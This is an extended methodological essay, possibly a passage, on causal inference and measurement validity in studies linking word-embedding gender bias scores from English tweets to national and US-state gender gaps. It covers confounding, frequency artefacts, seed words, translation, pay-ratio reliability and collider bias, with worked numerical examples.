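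The table shows the other kind, in which whole countries drop out. Suppose that female-leaning political language and a large share of women in parliament each made a country more likely to produce enough English tweets for the study. Countries with neither would be mostly missing, so many of the remaining countries with male-leaning language would have plenty of women in parliament. That would weaken a positive correlation. Selection could create the positive correlation that Friedman and colleagues found only if one of these factors made a country more likely to be included and the other made it less likely, which seems less plausible. As Lonati and colleagues explain, an unrepresentative sample limits how far a result generalises but doesn't by itself make the link within the sample false.

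More than one of the six can be true at once. When researchers disagree about the diagram, Bulbulia advises them to publish several and analyse the data under each.

### A common cause with no effect of language

An invented example shows how much difference "do" can make. Of 100 countries, half are highly developed. Political language leans female in 80% of the highly developed countries and 20% of the others. The gender gap is small in 70% of the highly developed countries and 30% of the others. Language has no effect on the gap. The table gives the number of countries with a small gap in each group.

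| | Female-leaning language | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Highly developed | 28 of 40 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Less developed | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All countries | 31 of 50 (62%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |

Among countries at the same level of development, language makes no difference to the gap. Yet 62% of countries with female-leaning language have a small gap, compared with 38% of other countries, because most of the first group are highly developed.

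Suppose an intervention makes political language lean female in all 100 countries without changing their development. 70% of the 50 highly developed countries and 30% of the other 50 still have a small gap, for a total of 35 + 15 = 50 countries. An intervention that removed female-leaning language everywhere would also leave 50 countries with a small gap. The causal effect is therefore zero, even though the observed difference is 24 percentage points.

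Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the general formulas. Here a is the kind of language and l is the level of development:

P(small gap | a) = sum over l of P(l | a) × P(small gap | a, l)

P(small gap | do(a)) = sum over l of P(l) × P(small gap | a, l)

The formulas differ only in how they weight the two levels of development. Among countries with female-leaning language, 80% are highly developed, so the observed figure is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The intervention applies to every country, 50% of which are highly developed, so its figure is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50. The second formula is correct only if development is the sole common cause and language doesn't affect development.

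A researcher who saw only the bottom row of the table could not tell that language had no effect. The row would be the same if development were irrelevant and female-leaning language raised the chance of a small gap from 38% to 62%.

A larger correlation wouldn't establish causation either. In the example, r is 0.24, the product of development's correlation with language (0.6) and its correlation with the gap (0.4). To produce the r of 0.55 between government words and the overall gender gap index in the same way, a single common cause would need a correlation of about 0.74 with each. Those are strong correlations, but several common causes together could produce the same r with weaker ones. Common causes can even produce a perfect correlation. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof for this extreme case, in which a common cause completely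 determines both variables and intervening on one does nothing to the other.

### What the intervention would be

"Changing the language" could mean more than one action, but it can't mean editing the Kenyan embedding, which only measures associations in text. Kenya would still have the same ministers after the edit. Programmers have reasons to edit embeddings that go into products, but Kozlowski and colleagues note that people who study culture rarely want to, since the associations are what they are trying to measure.

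The texts that people read are a more plausible cause, but there are many ways to change them. A publisher could rewrite its textbooks, or a government could replace "chairman" with "chair" in its documents. A newspaper could report more on the women already in parliament, or a party could nominate more women and so change the news. These changes might all raise the bias score by the same amount but have different effects on the number of seats women hold. For example, the party's nominations could raise that number directly, regardless of what people read.

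Wang and colleagues give obesity as the classic example of this problem. Diet and exercise can bring a person to the same weight but have different effects on the heart, so "the effect of obesity" seems to depend on how the weight changes. Some researchers conclude that they should ask only about the effects of specific interventions. Pearl (2018) disagrees in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*. Pearl, who developed the do-notation, takes do(obesity) to mean an ideal change to obesity alone, even if no doctor could bring it about. Pearl compares this with smoking. Governments can ban cigarette advertising but can't directly stop people from smoking. The effect of smoking is still worth knowing, because if smoking had no effect on cancer, no anti-smoking campaign could reduce cancer by reducing smoking.

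It is worth asking whether reading gendered text has any effect on how people vote or hire, because if it has none, reformers can give up on every policy that relies on that effect. But a ministry choosing between new textbooks and new job titles needs to know the effect of each.

A deployed language model is a more concrete candidate cause, because a developer can give one version to half its users and another version to the rest. If broadcasters use scripts written by such models, the male skew that Kazemi and colleagues found will reach audiences. We can't tell from the 2018 tweets whether that skew changes what audiences do, because the tweets predate today's chatbots.

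Standard methods of causal inference assume that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which may not hold when the units are countries. Kenyans read British newspapers and watch American films, so the effect of Kenyan language on Kenyan politics may depend on what people write elsewhere.

### The argument that language is a cause

Someone who believes that language contributes to gender gaps can still make a reasonable case from the correlations:

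1. Themes match outcomes. Political words go with political power, and random words go with very little.
2. Some of the links survive controls for other differences between countries.
3. Features of language that change slowly, such as gendered job titles, also predict people's attitudes, and current attitudes can't have produced old features.
4. So language probably influences attitudes, and through them the gaps.

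Friedman and colleagues also offer a mechanism, citing the theory that the gender a culture credits with more competence and status receives greater rewards. An analysis of individual adjectives in their 2019 study fits this theory. They took adjectives whose closeness to female words correlated with the gender pay gap across US states, and looked up how pleasant people find each one and how much control it suggests. The adjectives that leaned female in states with more equal pay scored higher on both measures than those that leaned female in states with less equal pay. The same was true for women's share of the workforce, of state legislators, and of mathematics and computer science degrees.

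The first premise is doubtful because causation in the opposite direction would produce the same match. If more women become ministers, people will write more female words near "minister" but will have no reason to write more of them near "purple". A common cause can also be specific to one theme. For example, a law that reserves parliamentary seats for women would both put women in parliament and lead people to write about them. The adjectives have the same problem, because people may write about women in more flattering and powerful terms where women already have better jobs. Matching themes make chance and some artefacts of the score less likely explanations, but they provide little evidence about the direction of causation.

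The second premise holds for only some of the links. The link between textbooks and women's legal rights remained after adjusting for income, but most of Napp's correlation with the Global Gender Gap Index disappeared. Friedman and colleagues reported their country and state correlations without any controls, so those studies don't show whether the correlations would remain with them.

Even a link that remains after researchers control for something may be due to that thing, if they measured it badly. In the example of the 100 countries, suppose the researchers misclassify a fifth of the countries at each level of development. Among the countries they label highly developed, a small gap then occurs in 68% of those with female-leaning language and 50% of the rest. The apparent effect has fallen only from 24 points to 18, although the true effect is zero. A bigger sample doesn't help. Rohrer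 cites work in which such errors produced false findings more often in larger samples, and nearly every time in the worst cases. Controlling for income or region also doesn't show whether language affects the gap or the gap affects language.

The third premise, from Lewis and Lupyan, is the most interesting because it addresses the direction of causation. Whether the word for a job is gendered depends more on the language than on the writer's opinion. A Finnish article arguing that men shouldn't be nurses would still use a gender-neutral word for "nurse", while a Spanish article encouraging men to become nurses would have to use a gendered one.

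Even so, a society may inherit both its gendered job titles and its ideas about women's work from the same ancestors, since languages and customs often pass down together. The diagram is then a fork, job titles ← shared ancestry → attitudes, and the stability of job titles doesn't rule it out. Job titles aren't completely stable either. English speakers replaced "stewardess" with "flight attendant" within living memory, partly because attitudes had changed. Grammatical gender is harder to change, so it should provide a better test, but it made no reliable difference to attitudes.

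The causal argument also has to show that attitudes contribute to gender gaps. Gendered job titles predicted speakers' IAT scores, but they correlated with women's share of science and engineering graduates at only −0.35, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few languages.

A single history could make all three premises true even if language had no effect. Suppose that women entered public life early in some countries, for reasons unrelated to income. Those countries would now have more women in parliament and more writing about women in politics, and controlling for income would not remove the link. Gendered job titles might also have faded along with older attitudes. I think the three premises justify testing whether language has an influence, but not concluding that it does.

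### Four uses of a correlation

How much this matters depends on whether someone is using the correlation to measure something, predict it, explain it, or decide how to change it.

Text can be used to measure attitudes even if language doesn't cause gender gaps. A historian who wants to know how people thought about women's work in the 1920s has no opinion surveys from the time, but can use books and newspapers. This works only if attitudes shaped the text strongly enough for the text to reveal them.

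Prediction requires even less, only that the correlation hold in places and years the researchers haven't yet looked at, whatever produces it. Friedman and colleagues write that embedding biases can help "characterize and predict" gender gaps, which is not a causal claim. But the predictions are rough. With an r of 0.53, using the government-word score reduces the typical error in guessing a country's political empowerment by only about 15%, compared with guessing the average for every country. For threat words and US pay, where r is −0.71, the reduction is about 30%. Official figures are better where they exist, but a score from text could be useful where they are missing or years out of date, or as an early sign that something has changed.

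Explaining a gap requires a causal claim, and explaining one country's gap requires more than an average effect. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling it correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads is no worse than calling tails on average, but given how the coin landed, calling tails would have won you the money. Similarly, a researcher could know the average effect of language across 99 countries and still not know whether Kenya's language is the reason for Kenya's gap.

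Friedman and colleagues hope their measures will "help inform global gender equality policies". Whether this requires a causal claim depends on how the bias scores are used. Suppose a government has a training programme that it knows helps women win elections, and wants to run it where women have the least political power. It could use a bias score to choose the regions. The government already has evidence that the programme works, so the score only has to predict where women have the least power. If the government instead pays for a campaign to change how people write about politics, it is assuming that language affects how much power women have.

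Such a campaign could also make the score useless as an indicator. If it made political language lean female in all 100 invented countries, half of them would still have a large gap, but the score could no longer help identify them.

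## What a bias score measures

In US states where threat words such as "scary" lie closer to the female words, women earn less relative to men. Word2vec learns only which words occur near each other, so "scary" moves about as far toward the female words whether people write "she's scary when she's angry" or "a scary man followed her home". The score therefore doesn't show what people in those states are writing about women.

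In 2019, Friedman and colleagues noted that the result fits a hypothesis from social psychology that men who feel their masculinity is under threat react by asserting dominance. On that reading, women are the threat. A year later, Friedman and colleagues wrote that it was unclear "whether women are threatened or threatening". The correlation is equally strong on either reading. But if the tweets mostly describe women in danger, violence and harassment might explain the link instead, and a state government would respond to it quite differently.

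A result has interpretive power to the extent that it explains what a link means, beyond showing that the link exists. Both papers describe their analyses as having "limited interpretive power". Looking at single words helps only a little. The 2020 study lists the ten words whose closeness to the female words was most strongly correlated with less equal pay. They include "suspicious", "dangerous", "toxic" and "scary", but also "goof", "lame" and "unsolved". The ten words at the other extreme include "slam", "gold", "tackle" and "played", which would fit reports on women's sport. Reading a few hundred tweets in which "scary" occurs near a female word, and sorting them by who frightens whom, would reveal much more.

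The name of a theme can also mislead. The researchers' program selected words separately for each statistic, keeping as few as three in the 2020 study, so the "politics" score they compared with women's seats may use different words from the "politics" score they compared with literacy.

The WEAT has a similar problem, because it combines four associations into one number. Apsel and Jones, in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models* (2025), separated these associations for the stereotype of men with careers and women with families, using direct co-occurrence in about 67 million words of web text. Men's names were equally associated with career words and family words. The effect came from women's names, which had weaker ties to career words and stronger ties to family words than men's names did. A country's score could therefore fall because people write more about women's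 jobs or because they write less about women's families, and the single number would not show which.

### Validity and reliability

Psychologists assess a measure's construct validity and reliability separately. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what researchers want it to measure, such as a culture's stereotypes about women. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same answer. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but inaccurate.

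That scale would do no harm to a correlation, because it still puts everyone in the right order. The errors that matter for the country studies are those that differ from place to place. If they are random, they pull the correlation toward zero:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the gap statistic)

Random measurement error weakens the observed correlation. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, researchers should expect to observe about 0.45. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the bias score responds to something other than stereotypes that varies with the gender gap, the score and the gap will correlate even if stereotypes play no part.

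### Rare names and anti-Black bias

Van Loon and colleagues studied racial bias in US metropolitan areas, but the fault their study exposes could also affect gender scores. They took a random sample of tweets from 2010 to 2014, removed retweets, and located each tweet by its coordinates or the user's profile. Of 384 metropolitan areas, 214 had the required 500,000 tweets, for a total of 1.12 billion. For each area, they used a WEAT to compare how close distinctively White and distinctively Black names were to pleasant and unpleasant words. A higher score should mean more anti-Black bias.

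The table compares the scores with five measures of racial animus. It shows the standardised coefficient for each measure, first with no controls and then with each of three sets of controls.

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Black share of population | Frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Warmer feelings toward White people | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
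| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All five correlations are statistically significant with or without standard controls such as poverty and education. But three run in the wrong direction. Areas with more racial resentment, more opposition to affirmative action and more segregation had *lower* anti-Black scores. A researcher who looked only at the top two rows would not have seen this problem.

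The last column adjusts for how often distinctively Black names appear in an area's tweets, as a share of all the names in the test. No coefficient in it is statistically significant. Van Loon and colleagues explain the result by a chain of steps:

1. People use positive words more often than negative ones, so pleasant words tend to be common and unpleasant words tend to be rarer.
2. Word embeddings tend to place common words near other common words, and rare words near other rare words, partly regardless of meaning.
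3. A name that people seldom write therefore drifts toward the unpleasant words, even if nobody writes anything unpleasant about the people who have it.
4. Where few Black Americans live, tweets seldom contain distinctively Black names. The Black share of the population accounts for more than half of the variation in how common the names are.
5. The WEAT therefore tends to give high anti-Black scores to places where few Black people live.

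Judging by the table, these places also tend to have higher IAT scores, less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation. If so, the same artefact would explain both the correlations that looked right and the ones that looked wrong.

The standard controls barely changed the IAT result because they describe the places, while the error is in the measurement. Adjusting for the Black share of the population worked better because that share largely determines how often the names occur, but it is only a proxy for that frequency. Van Loon and colleagues worry that word embeddings may contain other artefacts that nobody has thought to control for.

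Name frequency may itself be a sign of prejudice. If White residents avoid Black neighbours, they will mention them less, and adjusting for the names would remove part of what the study was meant to measure. Even so, the WEAT would add little, because a simple count of names would provide nearly the same information. The segregation result is a stronger objection to the name-count explanation. Its coefficient is −0.12 in all three columns with controls, so the name count explains it less convincingly than it explains the IAT result.

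### Word frequency in gender scores

Gender scores also depend on word frequency. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) scored 222,144 words in the English Wikipedia by how much closer each lay to female words than to male ones. With word2vec, the most common words leaned male. With GloVe, another embedding program, common words also leaned male and rare words leaned female.

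To test whether common words really do occur in more masculine contexts, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia five times and trained new embeddings on the results. Shuffling leaves the frequency of each word unchanged but makes its neighbours meaningless, so a valid score should show no link between frequency and gender. Common words still leaned male, strongly so if they occurred more than about 10,000 times. The researchers suspect the pronouns are the reason. Wikipedia contains "he" 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, so a program that groups words by frequency will put common words closer to "he".

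This could distort a comparison of countries in two ways. A word such as "government" may lean further toward the male side in countries where people use it more often. The distortion may also be stronger where "she" is especially rare compared with "he", which could produce a correlation like the main result for politics. If people write less about women in countries where few women hold public office, common political words would lean male in those countries. The score would then correlate with the seats women hold, even if people wrote about female and male politicians in the same way. The rarity of "she" would reflect a real difference in attention, but counting pronouns would measure that difference more directly.

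Word frequency probably doesn't fully explain the country correlations. Government words and communal words correlate with the gender gaps in opposite directions, which wouldn't happen if frequency shifted all common words the same way. But Friedman and colleagues used word2vec too, and their axis projection also depends on the length of each word's vector, which varies with frequency according to earlier research that Valentini and colleagues cite. Neither of the Friedman studies reports a control for frequency.

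Researchers could test for artefacts by shuffling each country's tweets, training new embeddings and recalculating the bias scores. Any remaining correlation between the scores and the gender gap would be an artefact.

Another option is a score that adjusts for frequency from the start. Valentini and colleagues recommend one based on pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

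score(w) = log [P(w near a female word) / P(w near a male word)]

Suppose "he" appears a million times in a corpus, 2,000 of them near "minister", and "she" appears 250,000 times, 500 of them near "minister". "Minister" occurs near "he" four times as often as near "she", but the rate is 0.2% for both pronouns, so the score is zero. In the shuffled Wikipedia, this score showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. It counts only direct co-occurrence, so it can't use the similarity between "minister" and "secretary of state" as an embedding can.

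### The words that define the axis

A researcher also has to choose the seed words, which define the two ends of the gender axis. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, tested how much this choice matters. They asked 247 people to rate 57 kinds of people, such as nurses, judges and thugs, on 17 scales, and compared the answers with scores from twelve embeddings. Most reasonable sets of seed words gave similar results. But when Joseph and Morgan defined gender by the labels from their own survey scale instead of "he" and "she", the correlation with the survey fell by about 0.5 on average. A researcher without survey data could not have predicted this drop from the labels alone.

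For race, researchers often use names as seed words. *Anchoring race*, published in February 2026, found that some sets of names work much better than others. Sub-Saharan African and European names gave the most stable axes and the closest match to human ratings, while American names generalised less well.

Even good seed words can produce a lopsided axis, although subtracting one end from the other seems to treat the two equally. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) examined this by projecting 180 everyday words with no obvious connection to race onto axes running from African to European names. In an embedding of Wikipedia and news text, at least 99% of the words fell on the European side. The tilt was much weaker in embeddings of South African news and Google News. A word's position on the axis was also more strongly related to its closeness to one end than to the other, and which end that was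 depended on the corpus. Word frequency explained only a small part of the tilt.

The same test has not yet been run for gender, but a similar tilt would affect how researchers interpret the Twitter scores. Friedman and colleagues treat zero as the absence of gender bias. If neutral words don't score zero, a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that a word leans female. A tilt of the same size in every country wouldn't change a correlation, but the tilt in the race study varied greatly between corpora.

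### Grammar and translation

In a language with grammatical gender, a word can lie close to the female words even when no stereotype links them. German writers call the sun "sie", which also means "she", because the noun for "sun" is feminine. In Spanish the sun is masculine and the moon feminine, the reverse of German. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) used pairs of nouns like these to measure the effect of grammar with the WEAT, and found it larger than the effect of stereotypes about what men and women do. As one remedy, the researchers tried removing gender markers from the text before training.

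*Gender prejudice is more common in languages with grammatical genders* (Young, 2020) describes a study of 45 languages that concluded that gendered languages shape prejudice against women. Grammar by itself could produce part of any difference in bias scores between gendered languages and others. The dictionary form of a Spanish adjective is masculine, so a list of positive words copied from a dictionary would contain "bueno" (good) but not "buena", and would lie closer to the male words for that reason alone.

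Translation adds errors even without grammatical gender. Napp translated English word lists from the IAT into every other language studied, but translated words rarely have exactly the same range of meanings. The Spanish for "career", for example, is "carrera", which can also mean a university course or a race, so its neighbours include words for students and runners.

Napp's data contain two scores for each language, one from Wikipedia and one from Common Crawl, which allow a rough estimate of reliability. The two scores correlate at 0.59 for the three stereotypes combined, 0.66 for careers, 0.49 for mathematics and 0.42 for science. If the corpora are equally good measures of the same stereotypes, 0.59 is the reliability of either one, and the average of the two has a reliability of about 0.74. That is adequate for an average across 63 countries but poor for ranking two particular countries.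 Some of the disagreement between the scores may reflect a real difference between the sources, since an encyclopaedia and ordinary web pages portray women and men differently.

### Who writes the tweets

Friedman and colleagues avoided translation by using only tweets in English. As a result, the tweets from many countries come from the unusual minority who know English and use Twitter. The 2020 study includes 310,000 tweets from Kosovo, where most people speak Albanian. People who tweet in English there are probably writing partly for foreigners, and may have more in common with English speakers abroad than with their neighbours.

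A country's score may also partly measure how its English speakers discuss the US Congress, which has little to do with how many women sit in their own parliament. The government theme includes "democrat", "republican" and "senate" alongside "minister" and "parliament", and tweets from outside the United States that mention Democrats and Republicans are often about American politics. The word selection may have removed such terms, but the papers don't list which words remained for each comparison.

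The gap statistics cover whole countries, while the bias scores reflect only people who tweet in English. How these people differ from other residents probably varies by country, because English tweets come from a broad section of the public in Ireland and a narrow one in Kosovo. If the difference were much the same everywhere, it would do little harm to a correlation. Friedman and colleagues also suggest that gender bias may be stronger offline, where people worry less about how their words will look.

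### Agreement with people

Despite these problems, the gender scores of words in embeddings do track how people perceive those words. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared the scores of 4,671 English words with people's ratings of how feminine or masculine the words are. The correlation was 0.63 for an embedding trained on film and television subtitles and 0.59 for one trained on Wikipedia. The scores from the two embeddings had a correlation of 0.71 with each other.

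Gender is also easier to measure than most other things. Joseph and Morgan found an average correlation of only 0.32 between embeddings and surveys across all their scales and methods, with much better results for gender than for race. They cite Garg and colleagues, who had earlier found the same pattern, 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity. Joseph and Morgan attribute the difference mainly to how widely the survey ratings vary. People think of a "mother" and a "father" as very different in gender, but their guesses about race differ less between identities, so there is less variation for an embedding to capture. A list with more racialised and fewer gendered identities might reverse the result.

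With the best method for each scale, embeddings ranked about 75% of the beliefs in the new survey correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking was almost perfect for the most extreme beliefs and much less reliable for neutral ones. Most people don't strongly associate words like "vote" and "society" with either gender, so the country studies may rely on embeddings where they are least accurate.

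All of this evidence comes from comparing words within a single embedding, whereas the country studies compare different embeddings. To test whether the scores show where stereotypes are stronger, researchers need evidence on differences between groups of people.

Lewis and Lupyan ran such a test on British and American English, using 31 IATs from a data set of more than 200,000 participants. They preregistered the prediction that if an association was stronger in one country's text, it would also be stronger among that country's participants. The data supported the prediction. Translation and grammatical gender can't explain this result, since the tests were in English and most of the participants were English speakers.

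Napp's 2026 study of body dissatisfaction offers further support. Countries where girls were more likely than boys to believe they lacked talent also tended to have stronger career stereotypes on the IAT and stronger associations of women with beauty in text. These three measures have different weaknesses, so they would be unlikely to agree if the embeddings contained only noise, although a shared influence such as national wealth could also explain the agreement.

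Lewis and Lupyan also had data on how strongly people said they associated men with careers and women with families. Across languages, these answers correlated at −0.08 with the language scores from subtitles and at 0.34 with those from Wikipedia, neither statistically significant. So the scores track reaction times better than stated beliefs. In a Carnegie Mellon University article on the study, Lewis cautions that critics have faulted the IAT for low reliability and for predicting too little outside the laboratory. Agreement with the IAT is therefore useful evidence, but it can't settle what the language scores measure.

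### What the pay ratio measures

The gap statistics need the same scrutiny. In their 2019 paper, Friedman and colleagues wrongly describe the US pay figures, which range from 69.9 cents on the dollar in Utah to 91.2 in Vermont, as what women earn "for the same work as men". The figures closely match a Bureau of Labor Statistics (2017) table for 2016, which also has Utah lowest, at 69.9%, and Vermont highest, at 90.2%. The one-point difference for Vermont looks like a slip. The Census Bureau conducts the survey behind the table, which would explain why the paper credits it.

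The table gives women's median weekly earnings as a share of men's, for full-time workers in all jobs. The bureau warns that the comparison doesn't control for skills, responsibilities, experience or specialisation. The main alternative, annual earnings of full-time, year-round workers, doesn't compare the same work either. It also fits the paper's description less well, because the National Women's Law Center's *Wage Gap State Rankings* (2017) puts Louisiana last for 2016, just below Utah. The 2020 paper describes the figures simply as women's wages relative to men's, which is accurate.

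The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Highlights of women's earnings in 2016* (2017) reports that, nationally, women who worked full time earned 82% as much as men, but among people with a 40-hour week the figure was 89%. In professional occupations, 46% of the men worked in computing and engineering, compared with 10% of the women. The earnings ratio also differed by race, from 78% among Asian workers to 89% among Black workers. States' ratios therefore differ partly because their residents have different jobs, hours and backgrounds. The correlation with threat words may reflect any of these differences, and it isn't evidence that employers in Utah pay women less than men for the same job. The only statistic in the country table about pay for similar work, which comes from a survey of business executives, hardly correlated with any theme.

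The state ratios are also noisy, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates them from a sample of households. Utah's ratio was 75.2% in 2015, according to the bureau's *Women earn 88 percent of men's earnings in Hawaii, among the highest* (2016), and 69.9% a year later. Connecticut's rose from 75.3% in 2016 to 85.1% in 2017, according to a later bureau release. The true pay gap in a state is unlikely to change that fast.

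The bureau publishes standard errors for the women's and men's medians. If the errors in the two medians are independent, the typical standard error of a state's ratio is about 3 percentage points, while the standard deviation of the 51 published ratios is about 4.5 points. Sampling error then accounts for roughly 45% of the variance between states, so the reliability of the pay ratio is about 0.55.

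By the formula for random error, the expected R² is only about 0.55 even for a score that tracks the true ratios perfectly. For threat words, Friedman and colleagues report 0.51 in 2019, 0.57 in 2020, and 0.61 when they selected the words using every state. Chance could lift a single result above the expected maximum. But a score from a few million tweets is unlikely to measure pay almost perfectly, so selecting the words probably fitted the score to some of the sampling error in the 2016 figures. Comparing the same scores, with the same words, to the 2018 pay ratios would test this, because those ratios come from a different sample of households and from the same year as the tweets.

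## Confounding between countries and between states

In the 2016 figures, Utah had the lowest ratio of women's to men's pay and Vermont the highest. The two states also differ in religion, politics and industry, any of which could affect both women's pay and what people tweet. Qin, Chua and colleagues (2023), in *Gender bias in cultural tightness across the 50 US states*, asked 15,425 people whether women in their state face stricter social norms than men. Utah had the highest score, and Vermont was among the ten lowest. Scores were higher in states with more conservatives (r of about 0.73), more very religious people (0.69) and lower GDP per person (−0.47). The respondents came from an online job site and were younger and better educated than the public, but two waves of the survey more than a year apart gave nearly the same ranking of states.

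Friedman and colleagues reported their correlations without controls, so every difference of this kind, between states or between countries, is a possible confounder.

### What could move both language and gaps

The table gives six candidates for the country comparisons. The mechanisms are guesses at how each could work, not findings.

| Candidate | How it could change the text | How it could change the gap |
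|---|---|---|
| Wealth | People write more, and about different subjects | More women have paid jobs outside farming |
| Schooling | More women can write, and write in English | More women qualify for professional jobs |
| Religion | People write more about family roles | Fewer women work full time or stand for office |
| Individualism | People describe what women and men do as personal choice | Women have more freedom to choose their work |
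| Population age | Older people write about different things from younger ones | Families have fewer small children to care for |
| Internet access | Poorer and rural people start to post | Women find jobs and customers online |

The evidence is best for wealth and individualism. In Napp's data, stereotypes linking men with careers, mathematics and science were stronger in countries with a higher GDP (r of 0.48), and also in countries that were already richer in 1960 or 1970. Today's web pages can't have made a country rich in 1960, so any effect runs from wealth to text or from something older to both. When Napp put income and individualism into the same regression, only individualism remained statistically significant. This is weaker evidence for individualism than it seems, because rich countries tend to be individualistic, and when two correlated variables are in the same regression,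 the one measured with less error is more likely to remain significant.

Napp also found stronger stereotypes in countries where people hold more egalitarian views about women in politics, education and work (r between 0.52 and 0.62). Like the link with the Global Gender Gap Index, this correlation mostly disappeared after controlling for either income or individualism, although the stereotype about mathematics was a partial exception.

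In Friedman and colleagues' country table, words about childcare and illness lean more female in countries where fewer women than men go to university (R² of −0.24 and −0.20). Words about victims and community lean more female where women's literacy is lower than men's (−0.23 and −0.21). These four themes have little in common, so a shared cause such as poverty or poor schooling seems a simpler explanation than four separate effects of language.

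The only evidence on population age is the correlation of 0.61 that Lewis and Lupyan found between a country's median age and its people's reaction times on the career IAT. It shows that age can matter in this kind of data, but not that it affects text. Napp warns that the amount of text in a language depends on internet use, and therefore on economic development. The amount of text can shift a score even if nobody's views differ, as the rarity of distinctively Black names did in the US study of racial bias.

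These candidates are hard to separate because rich countries also tend to be older, better schooled and better connected. *Parasites and politics* lists this tendency of cultural traits to vary together as one of three sources of false links between cultures, alongside common ancestry and geographical closeness. With 99 countries, a regression on all six candidates may not show which of them matters.

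### How far a confounder could reduce the correlation

A partial correlation is the correlation between two variables that remains after removing what a straight line on a third variable can account for. If x is the bias score, y is the gender gap index and z is development, then

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²)]

The product r_xz × r_yz is the correlation that development would produce by itself. The formula subtracts this product and then rescales the result, because removing development reduces the variation in x and y.

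Government words correlated at 0.55 with the overall index. If development correlated at 0.7 with both, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) between them. Controlling for development would then leave a partial correlation of (0.55 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.12. With 99 countries, the 95% interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.31, so the apparently strong link would be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

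The result depends heavily on the two assumed correlations.

| Confounder's r with the score | Confounder's r with the index | What remains of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.70 |

Controlling for a confounder whose correlations with the score and the index are 0.5, which most social scientists would call strong, leaves most of the link between them, while correlations of 0.8 are enough to reverse it. In the last row, the confounder affects the score and the index in opposite directions, which weakens the observed link, so controlling for it makes the link stronger.

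Friedman and colleagues didn't publish the correlations of their scores with income, so we can't check directly whether 0.7 is realistic. But we can use Napp's figures to estimate roughly how strongly income correlates with the Global Gender Gap Index. Napp's stereotype score correlated at about 0.3 with the index and at 0.54 with income. For income to account for the whole 0.3, it would have to correlate with the index at 0.3 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.56. Since controlling for income removed most but not all of the link, the real figure was probably nearer 0.5.

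If income and the index also correlate at about 0.5 in Friedman and colleagues' countries, income can't explain the whole correlation of 0.55 for government words. The score would have to correlate with income at 1.1, and a correlation can't exceed 1. If the score correlated with income at 0.6, controlling for income would reduce 0.55 to about 0.36. So income could well explain a good part of the link, but only together with other confounders could it explain all of it. The two studies cover different countries, though, and a broader measure of development might correlate more strongly with the index than income does.

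### Controls with measurement error

Controlling for GDP per person would remove only part of the confounding by development, because GDP per person is a rough measure of development.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In their simulated data for 120 summer days, sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, as it should. They then replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt, on a seven-point scale with a reliability of 0.4. Controlling for the ratings left a correlation of 0.33, which was highly significant. A researcher who had only the ratings would conclude that ice cream sales predict drowning even after accounting for heat. When they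 repeated the simulation 10,000 times, they got a false result like this 92% of the time.

The same thing can happen with countries. Suppose that language has no effect and that development produces the whole correlation of 0.55 by correlating at 0.74 with both the score and the index. Controlling for a perfect measure of development would then leave a correlation of zero. If GDP per person measures development with a reliability of 0.8, controlling for GDP leaves a correlation of 0.20, which is borderline statistically significant with 99 countries. If the reliability is 0.6, the remaining correlation is 0.33.

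GDP captures only some of the mixture of income, schooling, health and public services that affects women's lives, although economists may measure GDP quite accurately. Religion is even harder to capture, because the share of people who call themselves very religious gives little information about which religion they follow or what it teaches about women.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for the unreliability of each measure. These models give correct results only if the researcher's assumptions about the measures are correct. They also usually need a larger sample than ordinary regression does, and the number of countries in the world limits the sample size in comparisons between countries.

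### Controls that add bias

Adding more controls can also make an estimate worse, if any of them is a mediator or a collider.

The World Values Survey makes it easy to control for attitudes, but if biased language widens gender gaps by changing attitudes, this control removes the effect the researcher is looking for. If attitudes instead shape the text, it removes what the bias score was supposed to measure. The share of conservatives in a US state raises the same difficulty, because it might be a confounder that influences both tweets and pay, or it might be partly a result of what people read. Controlling for women's schooling would also remove part of the outcome when that outcome is the overall gender gap index, because educational attainment is one of the index's four parts.

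Women's share of Twitter users could be a collider. Suppose that hostile language drives women off the platform and that higher pay brings them on, because they can afford phones. Suppose also that hostile language has no relation to pay. If women's share of users correlates at −0.5 with hostile language and at 0.5 with pay, the partial correlation formula gives

(0 − (−0.5 × 0.5)) / 0.75 = 0.33

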